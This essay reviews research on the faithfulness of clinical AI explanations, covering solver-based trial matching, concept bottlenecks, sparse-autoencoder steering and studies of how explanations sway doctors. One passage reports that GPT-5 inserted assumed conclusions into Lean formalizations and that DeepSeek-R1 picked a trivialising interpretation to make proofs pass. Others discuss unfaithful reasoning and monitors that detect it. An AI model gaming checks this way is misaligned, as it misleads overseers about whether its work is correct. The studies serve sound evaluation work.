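VERDICT, the system from *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales*, decides whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial. A language model translates the trial's criteria into logical conditions, then searches the patient's record for the facts those conditions mention. It labels each fact "observed" if the record contains it, "imputed" if a stated policy supplies it instead, and "unresolved" otherwise.

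A solver then looks for a way to fill the unresolved gaps that satisfies all the criteria. If one exists, the patient is eligible, and the values the solver filled in become a list of assumptions. A second search finds the pivotal conditions. Finally, a language model puts the result into ordinary prose, but it cannot change the decision.

The case of the man with sudden breathlessness after a hip replacement shows how lenient this policy is. VERDICT accepted him for the trial based on his age, the only requirement his record confirmed, and listed 12 items for staff to check at the screening visit. This is sensible for a trial because staff will check those items, but it would work very badly for diagnosing depression. A record that mentioned only low mood would pass, because the solver could assume four more symptoms, two weeks' duration and significant distress. A diagnostic version would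 need a policy that treats unmentioned symptoms as absent, or one that gives no diagnosis when symptoms are unmentioned.

The developers compared VERDICT with the language-only matchers and with DLSC, another system that uses a solver. The scores are F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and drops when a system misses eligible patients or accepts ineligible ones:

| System | 552 patient–trial pairs, GPT-4.1 | 363 patient–trial pairs, GPT-5-mini |
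|---|---|---|
| VERDICT | 0.900 | 0.828 |
| LLMMatch | 0.884 | 0.776 |
| ZSPM | 0.835 | 0.615 |
| Chain of thought | 0.721 | 0.711 |
| TrialGPT | 0.359 | not tested |
| DLSC | not tested | 0.700 |

VERDICT came first with all six models in the study, although with GPT-4.1 its lead over LLMMatch is small enough to be due to chance. The reference decisions for 552 pairs came from a panel of five GPT-5 prompts, while people judged the other 363. With GPT-5-mini, DLSC did worse than LLMMatch, so adding a solver isn't enough to improve results. DLSC writes new code for each case and has no explicit policy for missing information.

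A single clinician, who co-authored the paper, also compared VERDICT's explanations with those of two other matchers, on 16 cases each, without knowing which system had written which. The clinician preferred VERDICT's explanation to ZSPM's in 13 cases and rated the other three as ties. Against LLMMatch, the clinician preferred VERDICT's explanation in 11 cases and LLMMatch's in three, with two ties. In four of the ZSPM comparisons, VERDICT had made the wrong decision and ZSPM the right one, but the clinician still preferred VERDICT's explanation in three of them and rated the fourth as a tie. Four cases prove little, but they fit the earlier evidence that a clinician's rating is a poor guide to whether a decision is right.

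### What the solver guarantees

When a program applies the criteria, the decision is guaranteed to follow from the encoded criteria and facts, and changing the pivotal conditions in the encoding reverses it. This guarantee doesn't cover the step from the text to the encoding, and VERDICT's flip rate on edited records was 84.3%.

Even within the encoding, the lists are easy to misread. Someone with four symptoms of depression, including low mood, would qualify for the diagnosis with any one of the other five. A solver set to find the smallest change might return insomnia, and a doctor might conclude that sleep was the deciding issue. VERDICT's developers describe a similar problem with its assumptions. When several would work equally well, the one listed depends on how the solver searched, and some listed assumptions don't affect the decision at all.

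They also traced all 59 cases in which VERDICT, running on GPT-5-mini, disagreed with the reference decisions for the 363 pairs:

| Source of the disagreement | Cases |
|---|---|
| Missing information that VERDICT and the reference handled differently | 31 |
| A reference that judged the trial's relevance more loosely than strict eligibility | 14 |
| Trial criteria that the model translated wrongly into logic | 10 |
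| Criteria that nobody could check from a patient's record | 3 |
| A trial description with its inclusion criteria missing | 1 |

More than half of the disagreements are therefore about what to do when the record lacks the needed information, and many of these are more choices than mistakes. The 10 mistranslations are mistakes, but in reading the trial's criteria rather than the patient's record. One of them confused "and" with "or". In the depression rule, changing "or" to "and" would require both core symptoms instead of either one.

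Encouragingly, none of the 59 cases was classified as misreading a finding stated in the record. But the records were short, synthetic and consistent, and the analysis covered only disagreements, so wrong findings could go unnoticed when the decision was correct. For example, VERDICT correctly accepted the 10-year-old boy with sleep apnea, but its explanation lists the criterion of a stable medical history with no relevant change in medication as met, although his record mentions neither. Three language-only matchers flagged the missing information, including LLMMatch, which wrongly rejected him because of his age.

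*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested whether models distort the facts to reach a particular conclusion, using 303 general logic problems. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 had to translate English statements into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and then prove or refute a conclusion. The checker confirms that the proof follows from the translated statements, but not that the translation is right.

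Both models rarely cheated when they did everything in one pass, and they usually reported failure when they couldn't find a proof. But when the researchers split the task and told the model to keep its translation fixed while it worked on the proof, GPT-5 added statements of its own in 107 of 909 attempts, usually after an earlier attempt had failed. More than half of these additions assumed the conclusion. DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever did this, but it sometimes mistranslated a statement at the start in a way that made the proof easy. In one case it wrote in its reasoning that a certain interpretation "would make the theorem trivial", and it adopted that interpretation.

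In a diagnosis, GPT-5's fault would be like adding "fatigue: 1" after the count has stopped at four. A hospital could catch this by storing the twelve values before the program runs. DeepSeek-R1's fault would be like recording "sleeps badly" as fatigue in the first place, and Kim and colleagues found that a second language model, acting as judge, could miss errors of this type. However, the models they tested were solving logic puzzles and knew what they had to prove. A model that extracts findings without knowing which diagnosis is under consideration is less able to fit the findings to it.

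### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck is a neural network with the same two-step design. Its first part predicts named concepts, such as "fatigue" or "poor sleep", and its second part predicts the diagnosis from those concepts alone. But both parts learn from examples, so nobody writes the rule that links concepts to diagnosis.

A concept's score can carry information that its name doesn't describe, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the first part scores fatigue from 0 to 1, and learns to give exhausted patients 0.97 if their notes contain the word "tearful" and 0.93 if not. A reader would see "fatigue: present" in both cases, but the second part can learn to treat the two numbers differently. The diagnosis would then depend on the word "tearful" even though tearfulness is not one of the concepts.

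*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage on photographs of everyday objects and animals. The researchers shuffle the concept labels so that each training image has another image's labels, then retrain the network. The shuffled labels contain no information about the image, so a network that relies on the concepts' meaning should do no better than chance, which is 10% with ten categories. Any accuracy above that is leakage. One existing design leaked strongly because its second part read the category from the exact concept scores. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage.

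*Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), which deals with a severe form of lung failure, uses two measures of leakage. The first is how much more information a predicted concept carries about the diagnosis than the true concept does. The second is how much extra information each predicted concept carries about the other concepts. The second measure might help to explain why Lin's depression ratings tended to rise and fall together, but true symptom ratings would be needed to separate leakage from symptoms that really do occur together.

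Each value in the librarian's table is 0 or 1, so the model can't pass extra information to the program through decimals, the most obvious channel. But its overall assessment that a patient is depressed could still change two doubtful symptoms from 0 to 1, and the program would count them like any others. An easy test is to add "her family doctor suspects depression" to a note and compare the values before and after. All twelve should stay the same.

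### Strict rules and clinical judgement

One objection is that clinicians don't diagnose this way. If a man has four symptoms, has been unable to work for six weeks and thinks constantly about suicide, the formula returns "false", but a psychiatrist probably wouldn't send him home because of it. The studies contain milder signs of this mismatch. VERDICT's clinician first disagreed with the reference decision in 15 of 32 cases, and on a second look called 10 of the 15 ambiguous. In one comment, a missing test result was "acceptable if listed as a to-do at the screening visit". Even with the correct stage, the lung cancer rules differed from the treating clinicians' plans for a fifth of patients.

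The usual reply is that a doctor can overrule a visible rule. The psychiatrist sees that the count stopped at four, decides that the threshold matters less than the danger, and records the exception. If she thinks the model missed a symptom, she can correct that value and rerun the program, which will use the corrected value. Correcting a chain of thought is not guaranteed to affect the answer. In Lanham and colleagues' experiments on school science questions, cutting the reasoning short rarely changed the answer.

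The reply is a good one for patients whom a doctor sees, but not for those the program has already screened out, because no one may be looking at the rule that excluded them, even if it is visible. The VERDICT paper makes this point about trials, where nobody reviews a patient the system never put forward. It adds that a strict policy on missing information would count against people with sparse records, who are more likely to have had interrupted care, poor insurance or a language barrier.

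A doctor can also overrule a threshold less visibly than by recording an exception, by recording a fifth symptom instead. With a list of pivotal conditions, the doctor can see exactly which entry to change, whether after reassessing the patient or to get treatment approved. The developers recommend that hospitals log and review cases in which someone later amends one of those entries.

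## Evidence from inside the models

Unlike a program, a language model that makes the diagnosis itself leaves no log of its steps, but researchers can measure and change the numbers it computes on the way to its answer.

A model processes text in layers. After each layer, it has a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. Later layers take these numbers as input and add to them. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) compare the process to a jury that works in relays, where each new panel reads the notes on a shared table and adds its own.

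A researcher with access to a model's activations can test whether the model represents a fact, such as the three weeks that the librarian's symptoms have lasted, and whether that representation affects the diagnosis. Finding the duration in the activations wouldn't be enough to show that an explanation citing it is faithful, since the model could represent the duration but base its diagnosis of depression on the word "tearful".

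### Sparse autoencoders and steering

Single activations are hard to interpret because each one usually takes part in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that converts the activations into a much longer list of "features", nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original activations from the rest. One typical example has 65,536 features, only 100 of which can be active at a time. This limit pushes each feature towards a single recognisable meaning. People or other language models label a feature by looking at the passages where it is most active.

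In symbols, the autoencoder approximates the activations *h* as a sum:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each *z* is how active a feature is, each *d* is the feature's direction (the pattern it contributes to the activations), and *b* is a constant. Steering means pushing the activations along one of these directions while the model is running:

h′ = h + αd

A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative α weakens it. If strengthening "insomnia" makes a diagnosis of depression more likely, and equally large changes in random directions don't, then something in the "insomnia" direction affects the model's answer. This doesn't prove that the model relied on it for the original answer, and weakening the concept is a better test of that.

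### A diagnosis that the prompt never names

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku chose which other symptom to check for in a patient. The patient was 32 years old and 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. Claude chose visual disturbances. It then wrote that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and that visual disturbances were a warning sign of it.

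Lindsey and colleagues used a relative of the sparse autoencoder with 30 million features and found that features for preeclampsia were active before Claude answered, although the prompt doesn't contain the word. The features for pregnancy contributed most to activating them, followed by those for blood pressure. The preeclampsia features activated features for two of its signs, visual problems and protein in the urine, which were also Claude's two most likely answers. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were also active.

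When Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the preeclampsia features, Claude's most likely question changed to one about loss of appetite, which is common in the gallbladder and bile duct disorders. So the diagnosis in the rationale had influenced the choice of question, even though Claude wrote the rationale after its answer. But Claude wrote that "this presentation" suggested preeclampsia, without indicating that the pregnancy had contributed far more than the headache.

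Another of their cases gave a less clear result. A 45-year-old man has had a month of worsening fatigue and breathlessness, and his ankles swell by evening. Claude asked about chest pain, explaining that the answer would change both the diagnosis and the urgency. The features for heart failure drew on the swollen ankles and the breathlessness, but the features for acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart) received only weak input from the listed symptoms. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether Claude had weighed how often each condition causes chest pain or whether the danger of a heart attack had influenced it, so the trace neither confirmed nor refuted Claude's written reasons.

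In one traced example, a model identified a likely diagnosis internally and used it to choose a question, but a single example can't show how often this happens. Lindsey and colleagues describe the cases as simple, with textbook symptoms. They report that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the published cases come from that quarter.

Even a successful trace covers only part of what the model does. When Claude named the capital of the state containing Dallas, one route in the model went from Dallas to Texas to Austin, while a shortcut led more directly to the answer. Queloz and Beckmann argue that this is typical. Several combinations of mechanisms may each be enough for a task, so no single one is indispensable. If a researcher suppresses one and the answer stays the same, the model may still have been using it. The same problem arises when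 researchers delete a symptom from a note that contains more symptoms than the diagnosis requires, except that nobody has a list of the spare mechanisms.

### Directions for 17 groups of diseases

Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, looked for representations of disease in thousands of records. They used 8,617 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV and 11 open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, with between 4 and 30 billion parameters. Medical coders had already given each summary diagnosis codes from ICD-9, an older edition of the ICD. For each model, the method was:

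1. Sort the notes by their main code into the 17 broad chapters of ICD-9, such as circulatory diseases or tumours.
2. Run each note through the model and average the activations over the whole note.
3. Convert the average into features with a sparse autoencoder.
4. For each chapter, take the average features of its notes and subtract the average features of all the other notes.
5. Convert the difference back into a direction in the model's activations.

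They built the directions from half of the notes and tested them on the other half, with no patient in both.

Single features separated the chapters well. The best feature for a chapter had an AUC of 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma models, where 0.5 is chance. A classifier using all the activations reached 0.90 to 0.93 in 10 of the 11 models.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also checked what these features respond to, using the ten best for each chapter, all of which are active on that chapter's own notes. In the Qwen models, only two or three of the ten were active on a bare label such as "acute myocardial infarction", and fewer than one on notes from a neighbouring chapter. They conclude that the features respond to the clinical story and not just to disease names. However, the notes still contained their "Discharge Diagnosis" section, so a model could read the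 diagnosis there without inferring it from the symptoms. DiReCT removes such text from its notes for this reason.

### Steering the models' answers

To test whether the directions affect answers, Vaidyanathan and colleagues asked each model which chapter a note belonged to, with a letter for each option. They pushed the activations along the correct chapter's direction just before the model answered. They chose the best layer and strength on one half of the notes and measured the effect on the other. These are the results for six of the models:

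| Model | Probability of the correct letter before steering (%) | Change with steering (points) | Advantage over random directions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 42.2 | +6.9 | +9.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 37.6 | +6.9 | +4.4 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 58.1 | +4.1 | +5.7 |
| MedGemma 27B | 49.6 | +1.9 | +2.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B, chat version | 44.3 | +1.5 | +1.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B, chat version | 55.3 | +0.1 | 0.0 |

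(The advantage can exceed the change because random pushes made some models worse.)

The study had four controls. The first used directions built from shuffled labels, to check that the procedure doesn't produce useful directions when the labels are meaningless. The second pushed the models towards the wrong chapter, and the third pushed them in random directions. The fourth pushed them directly towards the correct answer's letter, in case the chapter direction only encoded that letter, but this did not reproduce the effect. Weakening the correct chapter's direction also lowered the probability of the correct letter, which suggests that the models were using that direction.

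The evidence is fairly good for the Qwen models but weak for Gemma, where most effects are tiny. The prompt printed in the paper also pairs 11 of the 17 chapter names with the wrong range of codes. For example, it lists circulatory diseases under 460–519, the respiratory codes. If the models were given the prompt in this form, they had to choose among options whose names and codes often conflicted.

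Vaidyanathan and colleagues also steered three models as the models wrote free-text diagnoses. Steering towards the correct chapter produced 1.1 to 2.3 more correct diagnoses per hundred notes, while steering towards a wrong one made the diagnoses worse. A hospital could sometimes supply the correct chapter based on which department is using the system, but part of the gain comes from that extra information.

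Two of the results show that being able to read information from a model's activations does not establish how much that information affects its answer. In Qwen3 8B, the chapters were about equally easy to read from nearly every layer, but steering could move the answer by 28 points at one depth and only 2 at another. The medical model II-Medical-8B gave the same letter for about 98% of the notes, although its activations separated the chapters more clearly than those of any other model. Its activations alone would have suggested that it could classify the notes very well.

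### Clinicians' preferences

The study's last experiment tested whether a direction's activity predicts which answers clinicians prefer. Qwen3.5 27B answered questions about bones, muscles and joints with no assigned role, as a relevant specialist, and as an unrelated specialist. A senior orthopaedic resident and a medical student compared the answers in pairs for 38 cases, without knowing which condition each came from. Vaidyanathan and colleagues predicted in advance that the raters would prefer the answer that had activated the musculoskeletal direction more strongly.

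The prediction was right for 55.7% of the 194 judgments that weren't ties, which could easily be chance. It was right for 66% of judgments on the half of the pairs with the largest differences in activity, and for 76% on the top quarter. The description of the planned analysis doesn't mention these splits, and the two raters judged the same pairs, so the figures are less reliable than they look.

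The raters' preferences may also have a simple explanation. When the model answered as a blood specialist, it sometimes drifted towards blood diseases, which the raters complained about. Such an answer would activate the musculoskeletal direction less and would also be worse. Preferences also measure how plausible the raters found an answer, not whether its reasoning was faithful.

### Suppressing the signs of paperwork

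A model can also rely on features of a record that have nothing to do with the patient, such as its template or section headings. Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, tried to remove this reliance from small models that predict whether an intensive care patient will die within 30 days of leaving hospital. Their method tests what the models' predictions depend on, although the task isn't diagnosis and the models write no explanations.

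Mu and Chen had a language model label each feature of a sparse autoencoder three times. While training the layers above, they subtracted from the activations the contribution of any feature that all three labels called unrelated to mortality and an artifact of formatting or of removing patients' names. This improved predictions on most of their measures, though not in every setting. In a control with one model, suppressing artifact features improved predictions, while suppressing the same number of mortality-related features made them worse, so the improvement wasn't just a side effect of removing features.

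They also estimated how much each prediction would change without each feature. On 30 documents, the estimates ranked the features in almost the same order as actually removing them did (a correlation of 0.976). Palliative care and worsening lung disease raised the predicted risk most, and being able to walk independently lowered it most. A feature labelled "discharge mentions" also lowered it substantially, which seems to reflect documentation more than the patient's physical condition.

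A ranking like this comes from the model's computation, not from what the model writes about itself. A researcher could compare it with the criteria cited in the explanation of a diagnosis. But the ranking would cover only what the autoencoder captures. Mu and Chen's method deliberately leaves the rest of the activations unchanged, and a shortcut could remain there. Their labels also came from a language model, and clinicians did not check them.

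### Influence that passes through the reasoning

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, some of what influences its answer passes through that text. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) studied this in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* by changing text, without measuring activations. They added one misleading sentence to each of 8,627 medical questions, either a made-up clinical claim supporting a wrong answer or a bare assertion that the wrong answer was correct.

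GPT-5.4 chose the suggested wrong answer 49% of the time with the bare assertion and 21% of the time with the made-up claim. An assertion attributed to an authority raised its rate of choosing the suggested answer by 71 points, but one attributed to the patient raised it by only 4. A line such as "her family doctor suspects depression" might therefore affect the diagnosis much more than the same suspicion voiced by the librarian herself.

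On a subset of 1,153 questions, the models' final responses did not mention the misleading assertion 73% to 93% of the time. The two models whose full reasoning was available usually did mention it there. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 cases in which the smaller of the two, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, chose the wrong answer and never mentioned the assertion in its reasoning. They cut each piece of reasoning off at successive points, attached the part before the cut to the original question, and had the model finish 30 times. The original question did not contain the assertion, so anything that still pushed the model towards the wrong answer had to be in the reasoning.

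The wrong answer typically reached a probability of 50% about a third of the way through the reasoning with made-up claims, and almost three quarters of the way through with bare assertions. The later rise is consistent with a model that reasons more or less normally and then shifts its conclusion toward the wrong answer, but the experiment did not compare it with reasoning from clean questions, where models may also commit to an answer late. Zaman and Srivastava found a similar hidden influence by swapping whole chains of thought, and this experiment adds to that by estimating where in the reasoning the influence enters.

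A second language model read the larger open model's reasoning and detected 78% of the corrupted answers, with a false alarm rate of 5%. The highest detection rate from a final response alone was 32%. Linzmayer and Elhadad had told the second model to look for patterns from the same data, so it would probably detect a smaller share in new data. Outsiders don't have access to GPT-5.4's full reasoning or activations.

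### Which criteria predict an autism diagnosis

A study by Stanley and colleagues in *Cell* used a language model to examine clinicians' decisions rather than the model's own. The data were 4,272 records from 1,080 people whom a Montreal clinic had assessed for autism, 429 of whom received the diagnosis (Psychiatric News, 2025). According to IVADO (2026), a Montreal research consortium, clinicians wrote the records freely before reaching a diagnosis, with no instruction to follow DSM-5.

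Mila's *Using LLMs to better understand autism diagnosis* describes a language model that learned to predict autism diagnoses from reports. An added module picked out the most indicative sentences using attention, a measure of how heavily a model weights each part of its input. Repetitive behaviours, special interests and unusual perception mattered most. The social difficulties that DSM-5 emphasises were not among the most relevant criteria, according to Scimex's *Social skills may not be the most useful indicator*.

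This doesn't show that clinicians ignore the social criteria. DSM-5 requires all three for a diagnosis of autism, along with two of four criteria for repetitive behaviour. If most people referred to the clinic have social difficulties, those difficulties will hardly distinguish people who receive the diagnosis from those who don't, even if every clinician checks the criteria carefully. The module's sentences also may not have determined the model's predictions. Mu and Chen cite earlier work showing that attention can correlate poorly with a model's output. A stronger test would remove or change those sentences and see whether the prediction changed.

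### Testing a single criterion

None of these studies uses a model's internals to test an explanation based on diagnostic criteria. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' directions are far too coarse for such a test, since a single ICD-9 chapter contains depression, schizophrenia and dementia. Vaidyanathan and colleagues chose broad groups partly because sparse autoencoders tend to absorb narrow concepts into wider ones. Autoencoders can also learn different features when retrained on the same data.

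Labels for single criteria are possible. Leroy, Nimbarte and colleagues (2026), in *Utility of lay and clinical narratives for transparent autism diagnosis*, trained a small biomedical language model to match descriptions of behaviour to the seven DSM-5 criteria for autism. With similar labels for depression, a test could go as follows:

1. Write pairs of notes that differ in one criterion, such as sleeping badly or sleeping well. In ordinary records insomnia and low mood often occur together, so a direction built from unpaired notes might really represent depression.
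2. Build a direction for insomnia from some of the pairs, and check that it also identifies insomnia in new patients who aren't depressed.
3. Weaken that direction while a model diagnoses the librarian. Compare the result with random directions and with a symptom she doesn't have.
4. Repeat this for the other criteria and for cues such as "tearful", then compare the effects with the model's explanation.

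The expected results are the same as when a researcher deletes facts from the note, so the librarian, who has only the minimum number of symptoms needed for the diagnosis, is a better test case than a patient with seven.

The researcher would have to weaken the model's representation of insomnia in both the note and the model's written checklist, because the model could otherwise recover the symptom from its own line "insomnia: met". The test would also cover only the influences that someone thought to look for. To learn whether the family doctor's opinion had affected the diagnosis, a researcher would need either a direction that represents that opinion or a ranking of all the features, like the one that turned up "discharge mentions".

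## What explanations do to the people who read them

Doctors seeing a patient can compare a model's explanation with the patient's record, but they can't inspect the model's activations. If this comparison helps them catch wrong diagnoses, explanations could be useful even when they don't describe how the model reached its answer. Several experiments have tested this by showing people right and wrong diagnoses and recording which ones they accepted.

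### Radiologists and three kinds of advice

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, for a total of 2,020 diagnoses. Each case had a few sentences about the patient and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists typed in a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. A control group worked without a language model. The other three groups, assigned at random, received GPT-4's advice, mistakes included, in one of three formats:

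- a short answer with one diagnosis and little or no reasoning
- a differential diagnosis, with five candidates in order of likelihood and a brief reason for each
- a chain of thought that argued step by step for one diagnosis

| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy (%) | Radiologists' gain over the control group (points) | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75 | +5.0 | 25–31 |
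| Differential diagnosis | 65 | +2.5 | 63–80 |
| Chain of thought | 80 | +12.2 | 30 |

(The differential diagnosis figures for accuracy and for following advice count only GPT-4's first choice. In the right-hand column, the lower figure in each range is for wrong diagnoses with a correct explanation, and the higher one is for those with a faulty explanation.)

Only the gain from the chain of thought was statistically significant. The differential diagnosis did worst, and radiologists who received it accepted most of its wrong first choices. In three of the seven cases where GPT-4's first choice was wrong, the right diagnosis was second on the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, which discourages doctors from considering other diagnoses.

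They also conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors to identify and correct the model's errors. But radiologists followed about as many wrong diagnoses with the chain of thought as with the short answer, which gives little support for this. Some of the advantage came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in one more case out of 20 when it reasoned step by step, and radiologists accepted about nine in ten correct diagnoses, so that case alone could account for up to 4.5 points. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, radiologists were also about as likely to follow it if the chain of thought was faulty (94%) as if it was correct (91%).

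Spitzer and colleagues checked whether the better advice explained the result. The chain of thought's advantage remained in a regression that adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct. But the chain of thought had no significant effect in the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. In those cases, radiologists scored 90% with the short answer, 94% with the chain of thought and 96% with the differential diagnosis. Judging by the percentages, this comparison probably used only eight cases, and they were fairly easy, since the control group scored 78%. The comparison therefore can't rule out a real benefit.

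The radiologists found the three formats about equally helpful, although one of them made wrong advice much harder to resist. A hospital that chose a format by asking its doctors would have missed this difference.

### Text written to justify another system's diagnosis

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an image classifier made a diagnosis from a photograph of the skin, and GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, then wrote reasons for it. GPT-4V was given the classifier's prediction but not how the classifier reached it, so its explanation could match the classifier's actual process only by chance. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under a new title, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI. The figures here come from the preprint, and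 DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same main results for the published version.

In one experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 moles was a melanoma or harmless. The classifier was right about ten of the moles and wrong about two. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the important areas, a set of similar images, or GPT-4V's text. These are the changes in their accuracy, in percentage points:

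| Shown with the prediction | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Text | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The text made people more likely to follow the classifier whether it was right or wrong. Because the classifier was usually right, the text still raised average accuracy the most, by 7.7 points, compared with 4.8 for the bare prediction. Relative to the bare prediction, the text raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the classifier was right and lowered it by 6.5 when the classifier was wrong. If those effects held for other classifiers, average accuracy would be lower with the text than with the bare prediction for any classifier that was right less than about 58% of the time.

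The wrong explanations look a lot like the checklists that criteria grounding produces. Doctors look for melanoma by checking for asymmetry, an irregular border, several colours and a diameter greater than a pencil eraser's. In one case, the classifier mistook a harmless but unusual mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V matched it to the criteria for symmetry, border and colour, writing that one half did not match the other. Xu, Hu and colleagues report that GPT-4V rarely invented a feature and more often cited criteria that the mole met only partly or that were hard to judge from the photograph. The criteria for depression leave similar room for judgement. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article about the study, adds that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

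In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, from hundreds of skin diseases. Without help, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time. The classifier's prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points and the prediction with text raised it by 17.7, but the difference between these gains could be due to chance. Wrong predictions, in any format, barely changed the physicians' accuracy.

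Xu, Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that expertise protects doctors from bad explanations. Columbia DBMI quotes the lead author's view that doctors test an explanation against what they know, whereas for a less experienced user "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence". This may well be true, but the accuracy figures are weak support for it. Physicians who are right only 11.5% of the time have few correct answers that a bad explanation could change, and replacing a wrong diagnosis with the classifier's wrong one leaves their score unchanged. A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is more persuasive, because the students deferred to the classifier more than the physicians did.

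The text did help the physicians in one way, by making their confidence a better guide to whether they were right. The correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.49 with the text and 0.08 without AI. But physicians deferred more to the classifier when they saw its answer before making their own diagnosis. With GPT-4V's text, the share who were right only when the classifier was right was 19 points higher when they saw the classifier's answer first. The study had only about 19 physicians for each combination of format and order, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

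### Explanations that quote a guideline

Quoting a source should make errors easier to find, because the reader can compare the quotation with the answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* with CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and shows passages from clinical guidelines and a textbook. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, many of them about diagnosis. After answering a question alone, they saw CORA's answer and passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and then kept or changed their own answer.

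Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. How they responded to CORA depended heavily on whether they thought that at least one passage supported its answer:

| Situation | Judged a passage supportive | Judged no passage supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
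| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When the physicians read the passages and found no support for a wrong answer, they were very good at resisting it. But they saw support for a wrong answer in almost half of the cases where they had been right. Chanda and colleagues think the physicians had trouble distinguishing a passage that establishes the answer from one that is only about the right disease or drug. In the librarian's case, a model could quote DSM-5's rule about depressed mood accurately and still be wrong about how long her symptoms had lasted.

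The numbers are small, and nobody assigned good or bad passages at random. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have rated them generously because they already found the answer convincing. Because no group saw the answer without the passages, the experiment can't establish how much the passages contributed to the gain, or whether a second look at the question would have helped by itself.

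The melanoma system in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) is not a language model, but it comes closer to diagnosis by criteria. It looks for named characteristics in a close-up image of the skin, diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two, and then shows which ones it found and outlines them on the image. The step from characteristics to diagnosis is faithful by construction, as in the systems where a program applies the criteria. In the study, 116 clinicians diagnosed images without help, then with the system's diagnoses, and then with its explanations as well. The explanations made the clinicians more confident and more trusting but not significantly more accurate. A later experiment with dermatologists found that explanations raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points compared with a system that gave none. So even an explanation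 that correctly reports which criteria led to the diagnosis may help its readers only a little.

The ConfiDx study also tested how clinicians performed with its models, which were trained on hospital notes annotated with diagnostic criteria. The clinicians diagnosed well on their own, but when they worked with ConfiDx, recognition of uncertain cases was 10.7% better and explanations of the uncertainty were 26% better. This is encouraging because criteria should make it easier to notice that a record lacks a required finding. However, ConfiDx also seems to have used the clinicians' input as a reference, though it didn't simply copy it. The gains therefore came from clinicians and ConfiDx working together, and they don't show that reading the explanations helped clinicians catch more of ConfiDx's mistakes.

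If explanations let people reliably reject a model's errors and keep its correct answers, people with the model's help should do better than the model alone. They did not in the radiology or CORA experiments, and neither did the lay people in the skin study, who scored 75.8% with the help of a classifier that was right about 83% of the moles they saw.

There is even less evidence that explanations make errors faster to find. Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians about several ways of explaining a diagnosis from an image in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*. The physicians rated a written report combined with a box around the relevant part of the image best for speed, among other qualities. But half of them trusted false diagnoses, and the speed ratings were their impressions, not measurements of how long they took to spot a mistake.

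### What lay readers trust

Patients often read a chatbot's advice with no doctor present, so it matters whether they can tell good answers from bad ones. Afolabi and colleagues took 30 questions that people had posted on a medical forum and had GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer each one. Five physicians and ten lay people rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them:

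| Model | Accuracy (physicians) | Completeness (physicians) | Potential harm (physicians) | Trustworthiness (lay people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.03 | 4.19 | 1.69 | 3.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.65 | 3.24 | 2.03 | 3.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.49 | 2.98 | 2.04 | 3.83 |

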